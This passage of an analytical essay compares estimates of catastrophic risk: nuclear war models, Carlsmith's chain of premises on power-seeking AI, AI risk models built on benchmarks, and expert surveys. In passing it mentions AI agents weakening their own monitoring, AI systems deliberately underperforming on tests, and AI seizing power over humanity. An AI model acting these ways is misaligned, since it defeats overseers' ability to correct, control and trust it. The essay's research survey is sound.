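| Leaders launch in a crisis | Anything from 0% to 100% | No cases |

In the 1995 case, Russian warning systems picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Russia's leaders considered an immediate nuclear response but decided not to launch. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which a warning led Russian or American leaders to consider such a response. The rule of succession gives a launch probability of 1/3 after one such case without a launch, and 1/2 if there have been no cases.

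Since most inputs are ranges, Barrett and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which 10,000 times picked a value for each input from its range and calculated the annual risk. The mean result was 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with 90% of results between 0.001% and 5%.

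So about half of the mean risk comes from crises, even though the inputs imply that the two countries spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in one. The inputs also put the average yearly probability of a crisis at about 2.7%, so more than a third of crises would have to end in a launch on a false alarm to produce a 1% yearly risk of war. That fraction is towards the top of the range Hellman used for nuclear use from all causes in a crisis over Cuba, and it depends heavily on the assumption that leaders who received a false alarm in a crisis would launch half the time.

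The recorded alarm rates affect the result less than they seem to. The United States recorded six serious alarms in seven years. If the Soviet Union and Russia had them at the same rate, the two sides together had about 1.7 a year, or 63 over the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. If none of these reached the leaders, the rule of succession gives the next one a 1/65 chance of doing so. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and by the 1/3 chance of a launch gives 0.9% a year, close to the quiet-time half of the mean risk. If the true alarm rate were half as high, the result would still be about 0.85%, just as doubling Lundgren's list of harmless mishaps barely changed his total. The effect is weaker in the full model. By contrast, if leaders would launch on one warning in 30 rather than one in three, the result would drop to 0.09%.

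The alarm data are also old, because NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues assume the rates have not changed much and that the Russian system works like the American one. They think some of their inputs are probably too high, including the chance of a crisis, which they based mostly on the Cold War. They checked the result against the absence of such a war since 1975, but that record only rules out an annual risk above about 8%.

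They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values. The model is more useful for comparing policies. For example, if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because leaders would have more time to recognise a false alarm.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. He considers only systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true. Rose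 Hadshar lists the first four probabilities in a comparison of published forecasts.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
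| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| 5 and 6. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and that is an existential catastrophe | About 37% for both | 5% |

If the risk is constant, 5% over the 49 years from 2021 is about 0.1% a year. That assumption is especially doubtful here, because the first premise is that the dangerous systems have yet to be built.

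Hadshar compares the 14% with forecasts that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity. But the fourth premise requires only a very costly failure, and AI systems could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage while killing far fewer people than that. The outcome given 5% does not have to involve mass death either, because people could be disempowered and survive.

Carlsmith called his 5% "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, or over 0.2% a year. Progress in AI alone could justify a change of that size, because treating the first two premises as now certain and keeping the rest of his figures gives about 10%. Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%, or roughly 0.02% to 1% a year, by varying his inputs.

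Hadshar also lists James Fodor's far lower estimate of 0.0005% by 2120. That is one chance in 200,000 over about a century, or one in 20 million a year. It is a ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's original figure, though it covers a longer period. In a chain of six steps, two people's estimates differ this much if one gives each step about a fifth of the probability the other does, so the gap does not require an enormous disagreement about any single step.

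The wording of a step also affects the probability people give it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a similar set of claims. It pairs the third premise, about how hard it is to build safe systems compared with attractive but unsafe ones, with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. A reader could easily consider the claim about goals very likely and still agree with Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise.

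### Why a long chain can give too low a result

The best-known objection to such estimates, which some writers call the multiple-stage fallacy, is that people hesitate to give a step a probability of 95% or 99%, especially when someone has just asked them to consider how it might fail. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, compared with 74% if each is 95%. Dividing the same story into more steps can therefore make a disaster seem less likely.

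One example is the nuclear model's branch for wars that terrorists cause by setting off a nuclear weapon. Barrett and colleagues had little evidence for three of the steps: whether the attack would happen in the United States or Russia, whether it would look like an attack by the other country, and whether the alarm would reach the leaders. They let each probability range from 0% to 100%, so each averages 50% and the product of all three averages 12.5%. That average would have been 50% if they had treated the three as a single unknown step, and under 2% with six unknown steps. They call the inputs "somewhat arbitrary" but think a low product is reasonable.

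A second problem arises when people forget that each step assumes the earlier ones. Imagine that making AI safe is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and that a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong if safety is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Taken alone, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

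0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

which is almost three times as high. The first failure is evidence that safety is hard, so the chance of the second should rise to 82%, and the chance of the third to 89%. Multiplication works if one uses these conditional probabilities.

Carlsmith does define his probabilities this way, and he includes an appendix on the dangers of multi-step arguments. But it is hard to judge the probability of a fifth step as you would if four alarming things had already happened. As a check, he reduced the argument from six premises to three and again got about 5%. This is mildly reassuring, although he already knew his first answer when he made the second estimate.

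Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. If AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, governments might shut down similar systems, which would make the fifth premise less likely than it seems today. To tell whether an estimate is too high or too low, one has to work out how each step would affect the next, not just know that the steps are related.

The same problem affects uncertain inputs in the nuclear model, most of which Barrett and colleagues treat as independent. If officers trust their warning system too much, their leaders probably do too. When two probabilities are each equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, their product averages 25% if they are independent and 33% if they always rise and fall together. The ratio between these averages grows with each extra step that shares the same error.

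### Routes that the chains leave out

Both chains, like Hellman's, leave out some routes to disaster, and each missing route makes the total too low. If Carlsmith's 5% is right and AI could also destroy humanity's future in three other independent ways, each with a 2% probability, the total would be about 11%.

The 2013 nuclear model covers only a small part of the danger. Baum and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that model, later divided the ways nuclear war could start into two main groups. In one, a country deliberately strikes first, perhaps after a crisis or conventional war has escalated. In the other, a country attacks because it believes it is retaliating. The 2013 model covers only the second group, and only between two nuclear powers. Its median of 0.9% a year for this one route is about the same as Hellman's 1% for all routes, so either false alarms account for most of the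 danger or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

Carlsmith similarly says he is examining one specific worry among many. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds deliberate misuse, failures within organisations, and competition that pushes companies to deploy unsafe systems. These routes involve different steps. A terrorist could do great harm with an AI system that follows instructions perfectly and never seeks power, so most of Carlsmith's premises would not apply. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a single multiplication for all AI risk would hide such differences, and they give no probability of extinction. They also point out that evidence for one step, such as unexpected behaviour by a system, does not support the whole route to catastrophe.

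Analysts can add a route to catastrophe once they have thought of it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the harder problem with AI is harm that nobody has yet imagined, and to which nobody can therefore assign a probability. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one team should write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters should estimate their likelihood and cost. They base this on an American government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at a given time, place and wind speed. The process would reduce the number of unimagined disasters, but they accept that it could not eliminate them.

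### Risk models that use AI test results

Researchers have also tried to replace some of the guesswork about AI with measurements. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a method developed at SaferAI, a research organisation. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett of the nuclear model.) The team has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks by people who use AI. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

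In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $3 million. The expected damage is $30 million a year. If an AI system doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the damage would rise to $120 million.

Murray and colleagues first estimate each quantity without AI, using past incidents where they can. They then link each estimate to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. Experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate what the quantity would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They can revise their answers after discussing them. A Monte Carlo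 simulation then combines the results into a range for yearly damage.

This takes experts up to a month of part-time work for one model, so Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts' answers closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, whose answers differed from the other group's. To test the review process, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three.

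*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. Such models can estimate how much a more capable AI system would add to the damage from a given kind of attack, and which step limits the attackers most. Some of their predictions can be tested. One model implies that criminal groups will carry out many more ransomware attacks of a certain type once AI systems master a benchmark called BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect an increase large enough for security companies to notice, so its absence would count against the model.

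The method has not yet produced a probability of AI catastrophe. Murray and colleagues believe it could also work for biological weapons and loss of control, but they found that credible scenarios had to be too detailed to add up to a total risk. They expect to underestimate the total when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those events separately. For loss of control, there is also no baseline risk without AI to start from.

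*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Several of the problems they discussed also affect the older chains. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, so an error about the system's ability at one step is likely to recur at the next. But modelling these links is laborious, because five inputs have 10 possible pairs and ten inputs have 45. The experts also thought that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios.

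Murray and colleagues acknowledge both problems in their own work. For simplicity, they set to zero the allowance that standard models of this kind can include for unlisted routes. They also identify an error that could affect every step at once. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly, all the estimates based on its test results will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other input in a model that included it.

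Splitting steps more finely does not solve these problems. Murray and colleagues find that narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match to a benchmark, but experts may imagine a different attack at each step, so the product of their estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. They therefore stop dividing a step when there are good data on its overall success rate. This is a sensible answer to the multiple-stage objection where such data exist, as they sometimes do for cyberattacks.

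The models also describe a single moment, while attackers, defenders and AI systems keep changing. Jackson and colleagues doubt that one typical attack can represent the risk over a whole year, let alone several. Researchers cannot check a model against catastrophes that have not happened, so Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of it instead. For example, a controlled trial could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and researchers could compare the result with the model's estimate.

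### How many of the steps anyone has measured

The early steps in the nuclear chain rest on measurements. Officers counted the alarms, and historians can count crises and measure their length, although only one crisis was clearly serious enough. The next steps have only indirect support, from earlier analysts' estimates of how long officers take to explain an alarm and how much time leaders would have. The final decision has one precedent in quiet times and none in a crisis. More data on alarms would update an input that is over 40 years old but would reveal little about whether a president would launch.

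Carlsmith had no comparable counts for any of his six premises, so all of his probabilities were judgements. Researchers can now measure some of what the first premise describes, such as how well AI systems plan and carry out tasks. Reports of AI agents weakening their own monitoring have some bearing on the third and fourth, but the damage has been far below the trillion dollars that the fourth requires. Nobody has observed anything close to the fifth, in which humanity permanently loses power. The sixth is partly a value judgement about how bad that loss would be, which no measurement could settle.

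## Surveys of nuclear weapons specialists

Hellman, Carlsmith and others who multiplied the probabilities of a chain of steps had to guess the ones that nobody has measured. Survey researchers instead ask many specialists for the probability of the whole event and let each decide which steps matter. The largest such survey on nuclear war is the 2024 study by Williams and colleagues. It was a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk.

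### The 2024 survey

Williams and colleagues emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks. Applicants needed at least five years' work on nuclear weapons policy or a related subject, or two years' work and a suitable master's degree or doctorate. Of the 239 people who applied, 171 qualified and 110 completed the first of two questionnaires. To include differing views, the team asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. The team also recruited 41 superforecasters, and 401 members of the American public answered a shorter version of the survey.

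The median specialist spent about 7.5 hours on the two questionnaires and wrote 3,800 words of explanation, and the median superforecaster spent 13 hours and wrote 4,900. Participants received $525 on average. The main question was about more than 10 million deaths by 2045 from "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons", which covers terrorism and accidents as well as war.

| Group | Median by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Median per year | Middle half per year |
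|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 specialists | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.25% | 0.05% to 1.0% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.008% to 0.12% |
| 401 members of the US public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% | 0.05% to 2.1% |

The annual figures assume constant risk over 20 years. The middle half of the specialists' answers spans a factor of 20, which is more than the gap between the specialists' median and the superforecasters'.

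Participants who gave high estimates cited tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low estimates argued that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, that the prospect of mutual destruction deters leaders even in wartime, and that safety mechanisms have improved.

To judge whose forecasts deserve more weight, Williams and colleagues asked all participants to predict the specialists' median. The third of specialists whose predictions were least accurate had a median forecast of 25% for the catastrophe, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the most accurate third. This is weak evidence against the high forecasts, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, and a specialist who forecasts 25% will probably guess too high a median for that reason alone. When participants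 instead predicted their colleagues' views on nearer events, such as Iran acquiring a nuclear weapon by 2030, the most accurate specialists generally gave higher forecasts of catastrophe.

Experts disagree about how specific crises would escalate, as well as about the overall risk by 2045. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops with 36 nuclear specialists, forecasters and other experts. Participants read one-page scenarios set in 2029, each starting with 25 deaths in a clash between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, or their allies. They then estimated the chance of moving from each stage of escalation to the next, from 100 further deaths up to a nuclear attack on an American state. They could discuss their reasons but not announce their numbers. Even with these specific scenarios, the Carnegie Endowment found "an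 extraordinary level of uncertainty", because participants disagreed about the most likely paths to nuclear use and about how much the original crisis mattered. The wide spread in the larger survey therefore probably reflects real disagreement about how wars escalate, which clearer wording would not remove.

### Where the danger might come from

Williams and colleagues asked participants to suppose the catastrophe had happened and to divide responsibility for it among five pairs of adversaries and an "other" category. Russia and NATO received the largest share on average, but no pair dominated. Specialists who had chosen to answer detailed questions about Russia and NATO gave that pair a median of 25%, and the other specialists gave it 20%. The corresponding figures were 28% and 20% for the Korean peninsula, 15% and 10% for China and the United States, and 15% from both groups for India and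 Pakistan. The fifth pair was Israel and Iran. Only the Korean difference was statistically significant. Korea specialists may know something others do not, or they may overrate the importance of their own subject.

A catastrophe that began between Russia and NATO would account for a fifth to a quarter of the total probability, or only about 1% by 2045 (roughly 0.05% a year). A war between them would raise this probability sharply. Participants estimated the probability of various events by 2030 and how much each would change their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045.

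| Event by 2030 | Specialists: probability | Specialists: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills over 500 in a year | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| The same between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills over 500 in a year | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
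| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| A non-state group acquires nuclear weapons | 1% | 2 | 0.3% | 1.8 |

The multipliers measure how much participants would learn from each event, which can differ from how much harm the event would cause. A war between Russia and NATO would be dangerous in itself and would also reveal that deterrence was weaker than people had thought. A North Korean nuclear test, a summit between adversaries or an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first would leave the median forecast unchanged. The accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon would also leave it unchanged, because about half of the specialists would raise their forecasts but roughly 15% would lower them, expecting the shock to prompt governments to act.

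The medians are hard to reconcile. If an invasion of Taiwan has a 25% probability and multiplies the risk by 2.3, then 0.25 × 2.3, or 58%, of the total risk comes from scenarios in which China invades by 2030. If China had not invaded by 2030, a forecast of 5% should fall to about 2.8%. Yet specialists assigned China and the United States only 10% to 15% of the responsibility for a catastrophe. These answers are consistent only if an invasion would also make nuclear war more likely elsewhere, such as in Korea.

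The specialists' median forecast of a 5% risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 is even less consistent with their forecasts of detonations. Nuclear weapons cannot kill 10 million people unless at least one detonates. The median specialist gave a 1% probability to a deliberate detonation outside a test by 2030, 1.3% to a launch in mistaken retaliation, and 1% to an accident. These add up to 3.3% in under six years, or about 0.6% a year, which implies an 11% chance of a detonation within 20 years. Even if every kind of detonation carried the 20% chance of catastrophe that the median specialist's answers imply for a deliberate one, the risk by 2045 would be only about 2%. For the superforecasters, the same calculation gives about 0.15%, compared with their median forecast of 1%, which is a proportionally larger gap.

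The mismatch may arise partly because the medians come from different people, so they need not be consistent even if each person's answers are. Participants may also have expected more danger after 2030. But Williams and colleagues discarded at least one contradictory answer from 50 of the 151 participants, so some of the mismatch probably comes from inconsistent answers. The multipliers are a better guide to which events specialists fear most than to the exact size of the risk.

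### What six policies might achieve

In the second questionnaire, participants estimated how much six policies would reduce the risk of catastrophe and how likely governments were to adopt each one after a decision within the next three years. Williams and colleagues told them to count only the reduction caused by the policy itself and to ignore the likelihood that rivals who sign an agreement are already on better terms.

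| Policy | Specialists: cut in risk | Specialists: chance of adoption | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Superforecasters: chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secure crisis network links the leaders of all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Every nuclear state reviews how it might launch by mistake | 20% | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Five major nuclear powers limit high-risk AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 20% | 7% | 9% |
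| All nuclear states ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% | 6.5% | 5% | 5% |
| The US president loses sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| Seven nuclear states sign a treaty to stop making bomb material | 9% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | not asked | 42% | not asked |

Halving the specialists' 5% would lower the annual risk from 0.25% to about 0.13%. If the six policies' effects were independent, multiplying them would give a 65% cut, so the specialists seem to think the policies overlap. That makes sense, since a review of false alarms and a better hotline both guard against the same misunderstanding. Multiplying the superforecasters' separate estimates gives a cut of 36%, less than the 42% they gave for the whole package.

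Both groups favoured the crisis network most. Supporters said the Cuban missile crisis showed that leaders need to talk quickly, while doubters noted that some states have not answered existing hotlines. Respondents disagreed most about removing the president's sole authority. About 8% of specialists and 11% of superforecasters thought it would increase the risk by slowing an American response and weakening deterrence. Specialists with longer careers expected the policies in general to reduce the risk less.

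### Three earlier surveys

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and interested laypeople about nuclear war in 1988 and 1997. His question covered only attacks on military or civilian targets, not warning shots. In 1997 the median estimate over 50 years was 29% among 11 specialists and 30% among 23 laypeople. There is no sign in these results that expertise changed the answer, but the groups were too small to prove much.

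*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reports a poll that Lugar organised as chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Of the 132 experts he sent questionnaires to, 85 replied, and 79 of those estimated the chance of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" anywhere in the world within ten years. The median estimate was 20% and the mean was 29.2%. One person answered zero, and four answered 100%. The median for five years was 10%, so both medians are consistent with a steady risk of about 2% a year.

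Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) explains that Lugar and his staff picked experts they knew, that he telephoned some of them to encourage a reply, and that he wanted to draw attention to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Scouras had earlier criticised the survey for not recording the respondents' reasoning, which might have explained an odd cluster of answers between 50% and 59%.

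Most later writers ignored the warning. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), in the appendix to that review, collect examples of how people used the results. News reports often gave the chance of a nuclear attack as 29%, the mean, which a few very high answers had pulled up. One government library's blog misreported a 30% to 40% probability of other kinds of attack as a 30% to 40% increase in their likelihood. Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal* was sceptical, and argued that arms experts naturally overstate danger because it makes their expertise more valuable.

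Williams and colleagues give both 5% and 6.8% for a 2015 poll by the Project for Study of the 21st Century, a think tank (PS21, 2015). The threshold was more deaths than in the Second World War, or about 80 million. The question specified 20 years, but the think tank's press release gives the 6.8% risk over 20 years in one place and 25 in another. The 6.8% is the midpoint between the mean, 8.5%, and the median, 5%. The full report swaps these two labels, judging by its own remark that the medians were mostly lower than the means. The median of 5% over 20 years is equivalent to 0.26% a year. The 0.45% in the later table is too high because it combines the midpoint with a deadline of 2030.

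| Survey | Outcome | Median | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | Nuclear attack on a military or civilian target | 29% | 50 years | 0.7% |
| Lugar, 2005 | Attack involving a nuclear explosion | 20% | 10 years | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015 | Nuclear war that kills more than 80 million | 5% | 20 years | 0.26% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million | 5% | About 20 years | 0.25% |

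The later questions describe much worse events, so the drop from 2.2% to about 0.25% does not mean that specialists became nine times less worried. The 2024 specialists' forecasts for any detonation outside a test are a fairer comparison. They add up to about 0.6% a year, which is close to Tetlock's figure and about a quarter of Lugar's.

Lugar's respondents answered three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 79% of them thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack. By 2024, the median specialist gave only a 1% chance that a non-state group would even acquire a nuclear weapon by 2030. Fear of terrorism may therefore explain much of the high figure in 2005. The 2015 and 2024 panels' identical 5% estimates are harder to explain, because one panel's threshold was eight times the other's. Either the risk rose between the two surveys, as Russia's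 invasion of Ukraine might suggest, or people asked about a remote disaster tend to choose a small round number regardless of the disaster's size.

### How little a quiet decade proves

No nuclear attack took place in the ten years after Lugar's survey. Suppose one forecaster had given an attack a 20% probability, the survey's median, and another had given it 2%. Both expected no attack, so neither was surprised. The first had given the actual outcome a probability of 0.80 and the second 0.98, and the evidence favours the second forecaster by the ratio

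0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225

Someone who trusted the two forecasts equally in 2005 should have favoured the lower one by 55% to 45% in 2015, and by 60% to 40% after another decade without an attack if the forecasts stayed the same. It would take more than 110 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the lower forecast by ten to one. The 2024 forecasts are even harder to test, because reaching 2045 without a catastrophe would favour the superforecasters' 1% over the specialists' 5% by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.95.

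Polling more people does not solve this problem, because all 79 answers concerned the same event. The decade passed without an attack, which disproved only the forecasts of the four respondents who had been certain there would be one.

In the same survey, Lugar also put the chance of at least one nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack within ten years as high as 70%. Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks in the survey had happened by 2024. That outcome was about three times as likely under a 7% forecast as under a 70% one. The respondents also expected a median of four new nuclear-armed states within ten years. At most one appeared, North Korea, which carried out its first test in 2006. Only eight of the 77 people who answered had predicted fewer than two. The respondents clearly overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, which is a reason to suspect that their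 20% estimate for an attack was also too high.

### Who answered, and what has changed since

The 2024 survey probably represents specialist opinion better than the earlier ones, but its sample is uneven. A quarter of the specialists were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan. Williams and colleagues regret that very few came from eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East. The sample therefore largely lacks the people closest to Russian, Chinese and Korean decisions. The survey was only in English. Most respondents worked in universities and think tanks, and few had government experience. Those with government ties tended to give lower forecasts and those in advocacy groups higher ones, though the differences could be due to chance. If they are real, a sample with more officials would have a lower median forecast.

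The specialists also selected themselves. Those who consider numerical forecasts of nuclear war meaningless are unlikely to spend a working day producing them. People who think the danger is negligible may never have entered the field, which would push the median up by an unknown amount.

The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, but by official counts the fighting killed far fewer than the 500 people specified in the survey's question. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The specialists knew that date in 2024, so the expiry itself should not have changed their forecasts much, but they did not know whether a successor treaty would follow.

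Among the 25 specialists who considered a successor treaty, the median thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20% and gave it a 20% chance of adoption. A forecast made in 2024 should be the average of the risk with a treaty and the risk without one, weighted by their probabilities. If r is the risk without a treaty as a multiple of that forecast, then

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × r = 1

and r is 1.05. Giving up all hope of a successor would therefore raise a forecast of 5% to only 5.25%. This counts just the direct effect of having no limits. If the failure to agree also showed that relations between Washington and Moscow were worse than the specialists had assumed, the increase should be larger, and the survey's own figures suggest how large it could become, since actual fighting between the two countries would triple the risk.

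## Surveys of AI experts

Unlike the nuclear specialists surveyed in 2024, AI researchers have to judge systems that nobody has built yet. Survey organisers have handled this in different ways. In the oldest series, respondents assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. In the newest panel, they give separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

### Machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2023

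AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey. They invited researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, about 15% of those they reached. They published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

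In all three surveys, respondents imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in each survey. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that 38% of respondents in 2023 gave that outcome at least a 10% chance.

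That 5% can't be converted to an annual probability, because the question has no end date. The question is also vague about how bad the outcome must be, since an outcome could be extremely bad without being extinction. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked three more specific questions, putting each to a different random group of respondents.

| What respondents judged in 2023 | Median | Mean |
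|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of such machines is extremely bad | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 10% | 19% |
| AI advances cause this within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route. Yet the median estimate doubled when the question mentioned loss of control, probably because describing a route to disaster made the disaster easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit should have lowered the median but did not change it. Only the version with that limit can be converted to a yearly probability, which is about 0.05% if the risk is constant. If a change of wording can double the median, this yearly figure is uncertain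 by at least a factor of two.

Answers about timing shifted even more. The median respondent in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect all jobs to be automatable until 2116. Much of this 69-year gap seems to come from asking about jobs instead of tasks. Sarma and colleagues say that the second milestone also requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues add that framing a question about a single milestone differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

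Critics have focused on who responded. After the 2022 survey, campaigners and journalists often repeated that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from losing control of AI, but only 162 people had answered that question. Critics also suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more willing to answer such surveys. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by revealing little about the content in their invitations, but they could not rule it out. The response rate was 15%, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The share among everyone contacted could therefore range from about 6%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey data alone cannot narrow the range.

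*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half of whom favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This policy preference does not translate into a probability of catastrophe, because someone could reasonably want to slow down whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%.

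### Twenty-four risks over five years

The study by Saeri and colleagues covers a fixed period, late 2025 to late 2030, and uses a written scale of harm. It ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts included risk managers at banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers and government policymakers, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

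The experts spread their probability for each of 24 risks over five levels of harm, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the average probability of the top level, "catastrophic", was at least 10% for 18 risks. With the efforts, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. A 10% probability over five years is about 2.1% a year.

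These figures cannot be added to give a total probability, because the categories overlap. Eighteen risks at 10% and six at 5% would give an impossible 210%. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. Competition between developers, to which the experts gave 16.6%, causes harm by making other risks worse. Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, told MIT Sloan that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

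The probability of at least one catastrophe therefore depends on how far the categories overlap. If every catastrophe in the other 23 categories were also a case of dangerous capabilities, the total would be 21.5%, the experts' figure for that category. If the 24 risks were independent, it would be at least

1 − 0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 89%

The experts did not estimate the overlap, so the study does not show where the total lies between these figures, or whether it is higher than both.

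The results also cannot be compared directly with nuclear death tolls, because financial losses or the collapse of democratic norms can meet the threshold without mass death. The experts considered ten areas of harm, only one of which was physical, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may have concentrated on whichever area was easiest to quantify. Two of the five risks that stayed above 10%, environmental harm and "inequality and unemployment", could meet the threshold through financial losses alone. It is therefore unclear how much of any estimate refers to mass death. A fair comparison would rate nuclear war on the same scale, on which one bomb on one large city would probably count as catastrophic.

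The study's margins of error can also mislead. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how precisely the sample of 272 people estimates the average opinion of experts like them. It does not give the range of their opinions, and it could be just as narrow if they were all wrong. Saeri and colleagues call the averages summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

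### The expert panel's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

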